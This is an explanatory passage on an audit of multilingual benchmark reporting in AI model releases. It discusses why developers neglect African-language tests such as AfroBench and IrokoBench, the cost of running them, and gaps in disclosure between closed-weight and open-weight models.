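The audit also found that developers almost never used natively written datasets, naming AfroBench, IrokoBench and MILU. It is fairer to say that developers neglect regional tests, especially African ones. IrokoBench is a translation, and AfroBench is partly one. INCLUDE, which consists of local exam questions, is one of the three most popular datasets, and Anthropic has since reported MILU results for Claude Fable 5.1.

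Indirect evidence mostly suggests that low cost and easy access don't explain which tests developers choose, though developers weren't asked for their reasons in the audit. AfroBench is included in the LM Evaluation Harness, a free and widely used testing program, though it was added too late for some of the 23 releases. Ojo and colleagues spent about $2,500 per model to run it on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. That cost limited their academic team to two commercial models, but it is trivial for a company that trains such models.

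MGSM is a closer comparison for IrokoBench, whose mathematics test, AfriMGSM, uses the same 250 questions per language in the same format. The two tests therefore cost about the same to run per language, apart from extra tokens. Four reports include MGSM and almost none includes IrokoBench. Cost can't explain that difference, though with only 23 reports it could be chance. MGSM is also two years older, so developers have earlier scores to compare with. Scores in African languages would also look worse. In AfroBench's tests, GPT-4o got 88.8% of the mathematics questions right in English and averaged 57.3% in African languages.

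The developers with the most money also don't report the most. The audit gave each release one point for each of five disclosures, such as the languages of its training data and the languages it was tested in. Models with downloadable weights averaged 2.47 points, and closed models averaged 0.75. Only one of the eight closed releases listed the languages it was tested in, compared with 11 of the 15 others. The audit could count only what developers made public, so closed developers may run more tests than it recorded.
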